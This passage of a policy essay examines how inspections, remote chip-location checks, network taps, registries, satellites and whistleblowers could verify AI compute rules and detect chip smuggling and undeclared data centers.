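An inspectorate could choose most of the sites it visits by random draw and pick a few itself, so that it could still act on a tip.

### What an operator can hide before inspectors arrive

How much notice a site can get without undermining the inspection depends on how long it takes to hide the evidence. A modern AI rack can weigh more than a ton, and a crew may need hours to safely disconnect its power cables, network cables and, often, cooling pipes. Moving thousands of chips takes days or weeks. If a site has an hour between learning of the visit and the start of a movement freeze, as under New START, it can't move enough hardware to hide a large shortage. With the five days that chemical plants get, a determined operator might bring in a significant number of racks from another building.

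A data center operator can stop a job in seconds and delete its records in minutes, probably before even unannounced inspectors could get past reception. No notice period is short enough to protect this kind of evidence, so the operator has to give the inspectorate something to check the records against before it knows about a visit. It could send a hash of each day's logs, which would reveal nothing about the work. When inspectors arrived, it would have to produce logs that matched the hashes, which it couldn't do if it had deleted or edited them. An operator could still write false logs from the beginning, so inspectors would also need to re-run some of the listed jobs.

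Another weakness is that the whole country gets 32 hours' notice. A Russian general could not remove warheads from hundreds of missiles in that time, but a company could pause forbidden work at every site it owned. The inspectorate could avoid giving this warning by keeping staff in the country, much as the IAEA has regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo.

The movement freeze also needs different rules. New START restricted only objects large enough to be or contain a missile, but a chip fits in a backpack. Inspectors may not need to search every bag, which would be slow and unpopular. If a violation matters only when it involves 10,000 chips, and each rack holds 72, the operator would have to move about 140 racks' worth, so inspectors could concentrate on trucks and loading docks. A freeze should also prohibit deleting records or changing the chips' firmware, while letting customers' jobs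 continue. Under New START, too, inspections were not supposed to hamper work at the base.

### Inspecting without learning secrets

Managed access means letting inspectors check what they came to check while hiding the rest. Under New START, the host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. *New START ABA* describes other precautions. Inspectors could not use cameras, but they could ask the host to photograph something they didn't understand. They spoke to base staff only through an escort and could not publish what they learned without both governments' consent.

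The rules for challenge inspections allow the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can also ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. At a data center, the operator could cover screens and customers' names, and open only the randomly selected racks. The inspectors would read serial numbers without connecting anything to the network.

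Inspectors would still learn where the site is and how many chips it has, but governments have accepted more sensitive disclosures. Baker points out that nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

The two sides should settle most of these details before the first routine visit. At sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals, inspectors and hosts draft an agreement about how later inspections will work, according to U.S. regulations (*15 C.F.R. Part 716*). BIS helps arrange these agreements for new sites in the United States, so it already has experience helping American companies admit foreign inspectors.

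Some checks, such as opening a server to see whether someone has altered the chips, are too intrusive or too slow to do in a working data center. The inspectors could choose a few servers by the joint draw, seal them in crates while both sides watched, and take them to a neutral laboratory. After the owner had encrypted or removed its customers' data, technicians there would compare the chips with known genuine ones and read any logs. Chemical inspectors also take samples away for testing, and send them to at least two laboratories. Inspectors can't divide a server as they can a sample, so each laboratory would need its own server or would have to take turns.

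The owner might refuse to put a returned server back into use, in case someone had planted something in it. If inspectors removed four servers on each of 18 visits a year, and each server cost $400,000 to replace, the annual total would be about $29 million, which is small compared with the cost of a single large campus.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose going further by building a neutral data center that both sides have verified. It would run checks on sensitive data without showing the data to either side. They judge that rules on what data centers compute can't be verified today but probably could be after about five years of serious work.

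### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is the number of items. New START covered at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, while there were some 20 million AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025. Treaty inspectors could hope to see a large share of the missiles over the life of the treaty, but chip inspectors will never see more than a tiny share of the chips, so they would have to rely much more on sampling and on manufacturers' records.

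Most of the chips also belong to companies. A government can open its own missile bases by order, but it needs a law to let foreign inspectors into private buildings. The racks may belong to one company, the building to another and the data to a third. The chemical inspections show that private sites can be inspected, and the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) explains the process to plant staff, from the first notification to the paperwork afterward. But a chemical company can usually keep inspectors away from its trade secrets, whereas an AI company's most valuable secrets may be on the very machines that inspectors want to examine.

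The two sides in New START also had similar forces, the same inspection quota and the same reason to treat the other's inspectors well. Most AI compute is in the United States and about a tenth is in China, so equal quotas would cover a much larger share of China's sites, while quotas proportional to compute would send far more inspectors to the United States. Either arrangement could be hard for one of the two governments to accept.

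The biggest difference between inspecting nuclear sites and inspecting data centers is the evidence a violation leaves behind. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles on walls and equipment, which inspectors can collect on a cloth and identify years later. If they doubt a measurement, they can often weigh the drum of nuclear material again. A training run leaves the chips unchanged unless something recorded what they did. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. But much of that preparation is building secure recording mechanisms into the chips, which today's chips mostly lack.

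## Can remote checks stretch a small team?

Suppose a million exported chips are spread over 1,000 sites, and inspectors can make 100 visits a year. Four of the sites have each secretly sold 50 chips. If the inspectors choose sites at random, they have about a 34% chance of visiting at least one of the four. A cheap remote check that covered every chip and flagged the 200 missing ones would lead them to all four.

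Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests a two-step design of this kind for US export controls. A remote check would cover all the chips, and inspectors would follow up by video or in person when something looked wrong. Avellar considers on-site inspections too costly for routine use and would keep them for high-risk exports. But if inspectors visited only sites that failed the remote check, anyone who learned to fool it would avoid a visit. Inspectors should therefore also visit some randomly chosen sites that passed.

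### Timing a chip's reply

A remote location check, also called ping-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 6 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. A faster radio link would extend this limit only to 900 km. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed up light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip isn't in China. GPS is more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

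An outline of how to build such a system, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, has seven steps:

1. The verifier rents servers at known locations, called landmarks, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks ping each other to learn how delay relates to distance on local networks.
3. The chip's owner sets its firewall to let the landmarks' signals through.
4. The chip proves its identity with a digital certificate that its manufacturer installed.
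5. Each landmark in range times the reply repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only add delay.
6. The landmarks convert these times into maximum distances and combine them to find the area where the chip must be.
7. They repeat the whole check over hours or days, and flag the chip only if the results stay suspicious.

In published tests of the method, the median error was under 100 km. One test in Europe used 80 landmarks, and another in the United States reached similar precision with 450. That precision is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but locating chips in Taiwan or South Korea would require more landmarks nearby, or GPS as well. According to the outline, accuracy in the countries that import chips still needs testing.

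The method is cheap because it uses existing chips and rented servers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated in an earlier paper, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is less than a dollar per chip if it covers a million chips.

### How smugglers could fool it

The check depends on the secret key behind each chip's certificate. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then ship the chip to China and use the key on an ordinary computer in Malaysia to pass the check. They propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead. This method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

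Most AI chips also can't run the check alone. The server's main processor runs it for them, and must only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed. If the processor could sign the messages itself, it could pass the check no matter where the AI chip was.

Private cables give smugglers a smaller advantage. Estimates that narrow down a chip's location assume that signals take the slow, indirect routes typical of the public internet. Suppose past measurements show that a 10-millisecond reply usually means the chip is within 600 km of a landmark. Over a direct private fiber, a chip up to 1,000 km away could reply in the same time. That error would matter near a border but wouldn't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Johor. VPNs, which send traffic through another computer, only add delay.

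Chips that are switched off can't reply. Avellar notes that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in warehouses, where Nvidia's auditors had to look for some of Megaspeed's chips.

### Inspections and pings compared

In an October 2026 study, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared five ways to locate exported chips: on-site inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes remote location checks. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, about the results.

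CSET looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and remote location checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. For now, this would rule out some of the options in the Chip Security Act.

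The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

The million-chip example shows which assumptions matter most in such a comparison. Suppose a visit costs $10,000 and exposes every missing chip at the site. For $1 million, inspectors can visit a random tenth of the sites and find, on average, 20 of the 200 missing chips. The same $1 million can pay for a remote check of every chip, which finds more than 20 of the missing ones unless smugglers can fool it at least 90% of the time.

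The total number of missing chips doesn't affect which method finds more, because each finds a fixed share of them. The result depends on the price of a visit, the number of chips at each site, and how often smugglers can fool the remote check. If they could always fool it, inspections would find more at any price, so CSET's scenarios must all give the remote check some chance of working.

False alarms add to the cost. Suppose the remote check also flags 1,000 chips by mistake, and inspectors need a $10,000 visit to clear each one. The total cost rises to at least $11 million. Even if the check finds all 200 missing chips, that is $55,000 per missing chip, compared with $50,000 for random visits.

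An inspectorate has reason to keep some of its budget for visits, even though remote checks find more chips per dollar. Once remote checks cover every chip, another million dollars' worth of pings will find few additional missing chips, while the same money spent on visits could find chips whose keys smugglers had extracted. CSET recommends keeping inspections as a supplement, especially for enforcement after a remote check has produced a lead. For example, an officer can check the rack when a chip replies slowly, since a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has left the country.

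CSET expects remote checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but considers the size of this effect unknowable.

### Video calls and power meters

In a video inspection, an auditor directs someone at the site to walk around with a camera. This saves travel, but Avellar warns that a company could stage the scene or use AI to generate the video. An auditor could make faking harder by calling without notice and asking to see randomly chosen racks and serial numbers. These checks will offer less protection as video generation improves.

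Video is therefore more useful for finding problems than for clearing suspicions. If a company can't show an auditor the chips it claims to have, a visit is clearly worthwhile, but inspectors should treat a high-risk site as unchecked even if the company can show them on video.

Power meters also give one-sided evidence. Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 14 megawatts at full load, including the rest of the servers and the cooling. If the site never draws more than 7 megawatts, it can't have been using all the chips at full load, and some may be missing. But a draw of 14 megawatts wouldn't prove that all the chips are there and running, because an operator can waste electricity to hide idle or missing ones. The meter has to cover every power source, including any generators on the site, because chips could otherwise run on unmetered electricity.

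A normal reading reveals little about the type of work. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a demonstration in which an AI model used readings of power, temperature, memory and chip activity to tell training from answering users' queries and classify models by size. The paper lists resistance to deliberate deception as an open problem for such tools. Many of these readings come from the operator's own machines, so the operator might be able to falsify them.

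### Recording traffic to check use

A chip in the right place can still be doing forbidden work. To check how chips are used, Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes recording the traffic that enters and leaves a data center. The operator could falsify its own logs from the start, so the recording devices, called network taps, would belong to the verifier. Unlike the chips' own logs in Shavit's scheme, taps could be added to data centers that already exist. The process would work like this:

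1. Taps on the cables to the outside world copy all the traffic and compute hashes of it. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the traffic and keeps a list of the jobs it belongs to.
3. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator loads the matching traffic into a small, isolated computer cluster inside the data center. If it can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check.
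5. The cluster re-runs the job and compares the result with the recorded one. It has separate computers trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party, and it releases a result only if they agree.

As with the IAEA's mailbox, the operator commits to its records before it knows what the verifier will check. The sample can be small. If the verifier re-runs 3,000 randomly chosen pieces of work and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the work was falsely reported. Re-running 300 is enough for the same confidence that no more than 1% was.

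At a site with 200,000 H100s, 0.1% of the work is the output of 200 chips. That is about 6 × 10^24 operations a year, less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. This assumes the verifier samples in proportion to compute and the records include all the work.

That second assumption is a serious weakness. Taps on the outside cables can't see what the chips send each other inside the building, so they can't prevent a secret training run. They are meant to stop the operator from getting the finished model out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) identifies a possible way around this. Re-running a job on different hardware can give slightly different results, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. In the worst case, the operator of a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out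 a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The verifier could prevent this by re-running jobs exactly, which may be possible if the operator keeps enough detail about how it ran them.

Taps on the inside cables would help, but they are harder to build and more expensive. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives these estimates, as shares of a data center's total cost:

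| Where the taps go | Cost | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Cables to the outside world | About 0.01% or less | Requests, answers and files that enter or leave |
| Links to storage | 0.3–0.5% | Which models and data the chips load and save |
| Optical links between chips | 0.2–1.5% | Random samples of the calculations |

For xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion, the equipment for the outside cables would cost about $885,000. That estimate allows for 100 times as much traffic as Cankaya expects. Taps between the chips could cost up to $140 million. Some chips communicate over copper cables inside the rack, which are much harder to tap than optical fiber. Google links its chips so closely in groups of more than 9,000 that a whole frontier training run could take place within one group, and taps between groups would miss it.

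Stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trades, but nobody has tested the complete system for data centers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the isolated cluster by letting an operator show that it ran a job as claimed without revealing the data. Such proofs still take a lot of computing power. For a fairly small language model, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day.

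Network recording would change inspectors' work more than it would reduce it. Someone has to make sure no cable bypasses the taps and nobody carries a disk out, so Cankaya wants cameras, sensors or guards to monitor the building continuously. A small inspectorate could leave this monitoring to permanent staff at each site and use random visits to check the cables, the taps and the guards.

### A thousand alarms for a hundred visits

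Even a very accurate remote location check produces many false alarms when it covers a million chips. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, that is 1,000 false alarms. Network congestion is one cause, as the LessWrong post *AI Compute Governance* notes. Internet providers in some countries also send domestic traffic through other countries, which makes a chip look farther away than it is.

In the million-chip example, the inspectors would have 1,200 alarms, 200 of them real. If they made one visit for each of 100 randomly chosen alarms, about 17 visits would concern chips that were really missing.

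Repeating the check removes most false alarms. Suppose the verifier flags a chip only if it fails on three different days. If the failures were independent, an honest chip would have a one in a billion chance of failing all three times, and there would almost certainly be no false alarms. But some causes of failure persist. If 50 honest chips failed every time because of an unusual network route, the inspectors would have 250 alarms, of which 200 would be real.

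Grouping the alarms by declared site helps further. Chips in the same building usually share an internet connection, so the 50 false alarms may all come from one site, where a call to the internet provider could explain them. The 200 real alarms come from four sites. The inspectors then have five sites to look into instead of 1,200 alarms, which leaves at least 95 of their 100 visits free for other work.

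Grouping alarms by site helps even after a single round of checks. If 1,000 false alarms were scattered at random over 1,000 sites, on average fewer than one site would have six or more, so a site with 50 would stand out. A smuggler could respond by taking only two chips from each of 100 sites, but repeated checks would still flag those chips.

False alarms are a bigger problem when smuggling is rare. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If 20,000 of the million chips in the example were missing, 95% of the alarms would be real after just one round. The inspectors would have far more real alarms than they could check in 100 visits, and should start with the sites that had the most alarms.

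### Faults that look like cheating

A smuggler can evade the location check by keeping a chip disconnected from the landmarks, and the company that sold it can report it as broken. Suppose 2% of legitimately held chips are offline at any time because they are in storage or under repair. That is 20,000 chips, or about 20 per site. A site that had sold 50 chips would still stand out, but a sale of five would look like normal variation.

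Genuine faults are common. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a site with 200,000 chips would have 96 a day, and a site with a million would have 480. Many of these faults probably end with a restart, but an inspector outside the building can't tell a real fault from a faked one.

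The verifier could agree with the operator on a normal fault rate and investigate if the site exceeds it. This would catch only large-scale cheating, because honest fault rates vary with the age of the chips, the cooling and the type of work. Sampling works better for chips that the operator says are permanently broken. Suppose the operator reports 2,000 broken chips in a year but has sold 100 of them. If inspectors ask to see 45 of the 2,000, chosen at random, they have a 90% chance of picking at least one that the operator can't produce.

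Re-running recorded work creates a similar problem. If the result doesn't match, the operator may have lied about the job or made a mistake in its records, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every error as a violation. But if operators could always blame a malfunction, they would have less reason to fear being caught. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn which errors are normal, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive steps for finding the cause of any others.

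### Visiting sites that pass

Alarms can easily take up all the visits in a bad year, so the inspectorate should reserve some for sites that have passed the remote check. Suppose smugglers have extracted keys at 30 of the 1,000 sites, so the missing chips still seem to be there. Inspectors have about a 46% chance of reaching at least one of these sites with 20 random visits, and about a 95% chance with the 95 visits left over in the example.

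At such a site, inspectors should look for chips that have recently replied to the landmarks. If one of those chips isn't in its rack, someone has probably defeated the check, and may have done so at other sites. The inspectorate should then make more of its visits at random until it knows how many sites are affected.

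## What about data centers that nobody has declared?

Inspectors who pick sites at random from a list of declared data centers will never pick an undeclared one, however many inspectors there are. Remote checks have a similar limit, because they cover only registered chips. If a third of violators use undeclared sites, random visits can't catch more than two-thirds of violators, even if the team visits every declared site every week. That third would probably grow as inspections improved, because more visits to declared sites would give violators more reason to build undeclared ones.

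### The least-guarded route

Baker and colleagues apply this reasoning to a whole verification system. A violator could lie about a declared job, declare a forbidden job honestly and hope that nobody notices, run a secret job on declared chips, or use chips that nobody knows about. It will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the system's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance of detecting one on that route.

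Suppose a verifier would catch 90% of false declarations, 80% of forbidden jobs that were declared honestly, 60% of secret jobs on declared chips and 10% of hidden data centers. The system's detection probability is then about 10%, because a violator can choose the route least likely to be caught. Hiring more inspectors to catch 80% of secret jobs on declared chips would not change that, but raising the chance of finding hidden data centers to 20% would double it.

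Baker and colleagues add two caveats. Some routes may take more time and money than others, so a violator might accept a higher risk at a declared site if a secret one would take two years and hundreds of millions of dollars to build. A violator might also combine small violations on several routes, which could make detection more or less likely.

Suppose an agreement forbids using more than 10,000 chips for secret work, and the verifier designs each check to detect a violation of that size. A violator could use 6,000 hidden chips and another 6,000 at declared sites, and both checks might fail to detect the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as halving each check's threshold. A violator that needed 10,000 chips would then have to use at least 5,000 hidden chips or at least 5,000 at declared sites, enough for one of the checks to detect.

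### How many chips are missing?

Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips can escape a control system. Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, which is close to two published estimates, though these use different units. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at about 466,000 chips, with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, or 3% of the world's stock. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents.

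Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the smuggling route. At the export end, indictments and news reports allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for more than four-fifths of these, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed. The researchers reduced this count because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

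The increase depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody knows. Epoch AI assumed it was probably between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 2 million at a detection rate of 10% and 250,000 at 80%.

In China, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of the chips in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by what each might sell in a year, usually between 200 and 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers. Its median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents.

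Averaging the two estimates gave the final figure of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The separate estimates ranged from 180,000 to 2.3 million. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, but both methods rely heavily on what reporters happened to find.

The published estimates are also not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The ChinaTalk estimate started from this figure, and Epoch AI borrowed from the same CNAS model for its count of sales in China.

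Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the server trade that China and Malaysia reported for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has good reason to lie to Malaysian customs, but the importer has less reason to lie in China, where selling the chips isn't illegal.

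At about $31,000 a chip, roughly the price in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. But some of the gap may have a legitimate explanation. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so servers that travel from Malaysia to China through a third country can appear in one set of records but not the other. The total may also include servers without restricted chips.

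A shipment that Malaysia intercepted in October 2026 shows how such gaps can arise. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), the sender had declared the servers as electric components. If the servers had got through, Malaysia's figures for server exports would not have included them.

Searching for individual transactions finds much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian and Chinese records. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips in about six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. It says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

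None of these figures covers every missing chip. For example, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia.

The uncertainty matters less than it might seem for a limit on training runs. At full speed, 290,000 H100s could complete about 90 runs of 10^26 operations a year, and 1.6 million, the high estimate, could complete about 500. In either case, a verifier would have failed well before the 90th run.

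### Registries and sales records

The most complete way to build a list is to follow every chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible because few companies make the necessary parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialized packaging for AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. A registry would record each chip as it moved through testing and packaging to a data center. CNAS similarly proposes that US export controls require companies to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of owner.

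In principle, a registry can show that even a single chip is missing, but not where it went. If a company bought 40,000 chips and can produce only 35,500, working or broken, the verifier knows that 4,500 are missing and whom to ask about them.

Chips sold before the registry began are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

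If the registry worked, a verifier would need to search for old hidden chips only once, when an agreement began, because no new chips could be hidden after that.

### Satellites and power records

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests satellite images on two known data centers. The first is a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 its developer, Khazna, announced that work had started, and an image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. The steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August.

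The other case is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in spring 2025. After complaints, the company began removing the extras, and a satellite image in October showed 12. Analysts also used the visible cooling equipment to estimate the site's power capacity at 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. Such an estimate can confirm that a site is very large, but it is far too imprecise to show whether 10,000 chips are missing.

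In both cases the analyst knew where to look. FAS concludes that satellite images work best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and for tracking construction, but are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic and put the detection limit at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a computer classifier that recognized every data center above that size in its test and missed every one below it. Cooling explains the difference, because a site with 10,000 chips usually has large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

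The two limits may differ because recognizing a data center in a test is easier than finding one in a whole country. A nationwide search would produce many false alarms even with an accurate classifier, as remote location checks do. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that their limit depends on one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Infrared images could help, since a busy data center stays at a steady temperature all day. Scher and Thiergart also mention existing methods for detecting underground construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide chips under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. According to the paper, nobody has shown that underwater sites could be large enough to train frontier models.

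Power companies can look for customers whose consumption is high and hardly changes between day and night. With a threshold of 10 megawatts, the search would cover perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It would also pick up smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of other businesses use about as much electricity. A hidden site with its own generators wouldn't appear in the power company's records.

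These limits are too high for some compute rules. A year-long run of 10^26 operations would need about 3,170 H100s drawing roughly 3 megawatts, which probably wouldn't show up in satellite images or power records. A run of 10^27 operations would need about 32 megawatts, which should be visible if nobody hides it. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could perhaps conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

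### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Spies, intercepted messages and whistleblowers can reveal a site of any size, but the chance that they do depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it that year is about 64% if 50 people know and about 10% if five do. A violator can also choose loyal staff, which is why Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective these methods are.

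Rewards could encourage people to report undeclared data centers. CNAS recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties and has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011. For an export violation with a $200 million fine, the reward would be $20 million to $60 million. A state's own engineers would be harder to persuade, since they might have to flee the country to collect a reward.

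Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centers without the other side's permission, but they may be unable to show their evidence to anyone else. An inspectorate would therefore need some right to enter a suspicious building, such as a right to carry out challenge inspections, to turn a secret tip into a finding that other governments accept.

| Method | Smallest site it can find | Main weakness |
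|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Can reveal one missing chip, but not where it is | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Satellite images | About 10 MW at best; 50–100 MW is more comfortable | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Power records | About 10 MW | Private generators and similar industrial customers |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Any size | Small, loyal staffs |

### Estimating what is still missing

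After searching, a verifier will want to know how many sites it has missed. It can estimate this with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. The method also works with two lists of data centers.

Suppose satellite analysts find 120 data centers. Power companies separately find 80, of which 60 are also on the satellite list. The satellites therefore found 60 of the 80, or 75%. If they found the same share of all data centers, the total is 120 divided by 0.75, or 160. In general:

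estimated total = (sites on list A × sites on list B) ÷ sites on both lists

The two lists together contain 140 different sites, so about 20 are on neither. With an overlap this size, the true number missing from both could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 through chance alone.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a site's chance of being on the other. Smugglers break this assumption, because those who hide chips from satellites will usually hide them from the power company too.

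Suppose there are 200 sites, 100 open and 100 concealed. Each search finds 90% of the open sites and 10% of the concealed ones, so each list has 100 sites. About 81 open sites and one concealed site appear on both. The formula gives a total of 100 × 100 ÷ 82, or about 122. Since the lists contain 118 different sites, the verifier would conclude that it had missed only four, when it had actually missed 82.

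When concealment hinders both searches, the result is best treated as a minimum. If the lists overlap too little, for example because each covers different countries, the formula gives too high a total.

A verifier can get a better test from a source that violators find harder to control. Suppose insiders report ten data centers, inspectors confirm that all ten exist, and four were on neither list. The two lists together may then cover only about 60% of data centers, although ten reports are too few for a precise figure.

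The same method could improve the smuggling estimates if investigators matched the serial numbers of chips on sale in China with those of chips missing from exporters' customers. They can't do this at present, and Epoch AI notes that it is unclear how many of the servers that reporters saw on sale came from the Supermicro case.

### A limit of 16 chips

A violator can also spread its chips over many small rooms. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for AI agreements, four of which give thresholds. The strictest, a draft treaty that Scher and others published in 2025, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two of the other proposals set thresholds at the equivalent of roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

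One objection is that a threshold of 16 chips is needlessly low. The largest training runs in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and 16 H100s running at half speed would need almost 2,000 years to do that many. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years. Clusters this small would also lack the memory to train such a large model.

The drafters reply that their treaty sets the limit at 10^24 operations, a five-hundredth as many, and that H100s can train in 8-bit twice as fast as the objection assumes. On those figures, 16 chips at half speed would reach the limit in two years, and 64 in six months.

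The reply seems stronger, mainly because of what the objection assumes about algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 15 months, and after three and a half years a run of 10^24 operations could match one that had needed 5 × 10^26 at the start. The rate is very uncertain, and a treaty that also restricted research might slow progress.

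Enforcing the limit is harder than justifying it. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home car chargers, so they wouldn't show up in satellite images or stand out to a power company. A low limit would still help inspectors who came across a larger group, such as 40 unregistered chips in a warehouse. Having the chips there would already be a violation, so the inspectors wouldn't have to prove what anyone had used them for.

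The limit applies to each building, so a violator could try to connect several. At full speed, two groups of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in a year, and about 200 groups could reach 10^26. Slow connections between buildings would make this inefficient, though less so as distributed training improves. The registry would therefore have to show how many small groups of chips each owner has, including those held through other companies.

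A low limit also brings many more people under the rules. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to thousands of chips used for months, partly because checking smaller groups would intrude on users of less powerful computers and even consumer hardware. It would also require more precise methods, since small violations are hard to distinguish from measurement errors. They doubt that any verification system could hold back a fixed level of AI capability forever, but they think one could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defenses before many others can build them.

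## What detection rate do compute rules need, and how many inspectors would that take?

A compute rule needs a high detection rate when violators gain a lot, penalties are weak, or inspectors have little time to act. Export controls, domestic duties on AI companies and an international limit on training differ so much in these respects that a team large enough for one could be far too small for another. The estimates below cover only declared sites and use illustrative values for gains, losses and set-up costs.

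### Export controls

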